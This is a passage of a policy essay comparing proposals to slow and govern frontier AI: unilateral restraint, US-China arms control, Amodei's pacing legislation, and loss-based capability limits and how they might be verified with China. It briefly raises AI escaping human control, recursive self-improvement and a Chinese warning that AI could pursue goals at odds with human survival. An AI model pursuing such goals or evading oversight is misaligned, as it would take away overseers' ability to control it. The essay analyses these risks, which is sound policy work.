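| Lifland's pause and deal | A joint slowdown lasting many years | Tracking of AI chips, in one version of the deal |

#### Restraint as a grand strategy

Lonergan and Jensen write that the United States should "strive to be the global leader in AI", and they expect several centres of power in the coming decades. They do not think China's pursuit of AI threatens American survival. In their view, a gap between the two countries matters only if it becomes large enough to endanger the American homeland.

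They would therefore rely less on export controls and other punishments, which risk provoking China into cutting off mineral exports. They would focus instead on data, chips, energy and supply chains at home, and on looser economic partnerships abroad. They also expect AI-enabled drones to let the armed forces shrink without losing combat power.

This is the easiest of the proposals to carry out, because Washington could adopt it on its own, and it would remove some of the behaviour that alarms other states. But it depends on nuclear deterrence surviving advanced AI, and the essay gives no way to tell when a gap has become dangerous. The essay also recommends lighter regulation so that American companies can grow faster. Washington would be less hostile to China, but the American AI industry would move as quickly as before, and the risk of losing control of AI would be no smaller.

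#### Détente through arms control

Ferguson takes Chinese fear much more seriously. He compares 2026 to the years of the American nuclear monopoly and calls Beijing's insecurity rational. He thinks Xi might act before the United States can use its advantage, most likely over Taiwan. China could do this without an invasion or even a blockade, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring the United States to resist.

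He proposes that American companies make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. The United States and China would then use their joint lead over everyone else to keep models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers did with the bomb in the late 1960s. Both governments have reason to fear criminals and terrorists with such models, so each may want to prevent their spread anyway.

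Time is a problem for this plan. Ferguson himself reports Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, and part of that period has passed. A new regime would have to cover later models, and China would have to stop its companies from publishing them, ending a practice that has won Chinese labs customers around the world.

Ferguson also has to explain why China would negotiate while it is behind. He says the Soviet Union refused to discuss limits on its strategic forces until it had caught up, but argues that China needs a deal now because its weakness leaves it open to an American attack. The early history of nuclear negotiations counts against him. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it offered in the Baruch Plan to hand atomic energy over to an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept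 its bombs until the inspections were working. The two countries first agreed to limit their strategic weapons in 1972, when they were roughly equal. This history also counts against Aschenbrenner's view that a safety treaty between equals is fanciful and that a clear leader could obtain one.

#### Pacing American AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He instead outlines legislation that would not wait for a treaty, based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI without people in charge), and a slower pace at the frontier. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his response to the objection that China would catch up: the United States has other ways to restrain China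 and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Those other ways include three bills that would tighten controls on chips.

The American lead over China that Amodei relies on is short. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than that lead, so some agreement with Beijing is probably unavoidable. Even Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, or an eighth of a 12-month one, if Chinese labs kept working at the same speed. If the leading country slows down alone, it moves towards a balance of power even if it doesn't intend to. For a realist this favours pacing, but Amodei regards it as a disadvantage that chip controls must offset.

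Foreign governments would also want proof that American companies had slowed down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Embedded evaluators would check the figures.

An early trial shows how hard it is to prove restraint to a rival. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The outside evaluators published their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The company's caution is reasonable, but a Chinese official would have to take the conclusions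 on trust, since the details that would prove restraint are often the ones that would help a rival catch up.

#### Limits on capability

Altman and Brockman would let AI become more capable in steps. Before crossing each threshold, a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. They argue that the rules must be shared so that careful labs are not left behind. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

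They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Researchers often use loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. A fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 means a fall in perplexity from about 7.4 to 6.7. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each lab promise not to cross common limits on such scores until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

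Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's scores on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he warns that a limit based on loss has drawbacks that a complete pacing system would have to offset. Loss is measured after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as an assistant. A lab could stop the first stage just short of the limit and then make the model far more capable in the second.

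The two companies' exchange is useful because labs rarely publish such figures, and any agreement needs a common measure. Extending the exchange to China would be much harder. An inspector would need access to the raw model and a test text that the lab had never used in training, and would still have to find any undeclared models.

Altman has also called for an international body. At a summit in India earlier in 2026, he compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (2026). The agency has caught states cheating, but it mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China accept only limited, voluntary inspections, and each can veto action by the UN Security Council. An AI agency on the same model could help the two leading powers restrain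 others, as Ferguson wants, but it would do little to restrain those two.

### What China might accept

Chinese officials worry about AI but do not want to slow it down. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security listed six main risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime, while Beijing rejected American calls for slower development. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, several senior advisers rejected the proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. He wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy instead of holding it back, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026).

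Some official Chinese statements now express more concern about AI. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who calls this the strongest statement of its kind in such an authoritative publication. But the *Qiushi* article did not call for a slowdown, and Zhipu, a leading Chinese lab, wants its next model to train itself fully.

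A few days later, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that both sides wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting gives few details. Each country could benefit from a rule requiring human involvement, but neither could easily confirm that the other was following it, because satellites can't show whether an officer or a program approved an attack.

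The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 suggests where an agreement might begin. The Soviet Union signed it while well behind the United States in nuclear weapons, so a weaker power will sometimes sign before it has caught up. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two governments could not agree on inspections. Large data centres and the chips inside them are comparable to atmospheric tests because they are hard to hide. Loss scores, training methods and military uses are closer to underground tests. Rendall and colleagues expect outsiders to be able to see less over time, since better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware.
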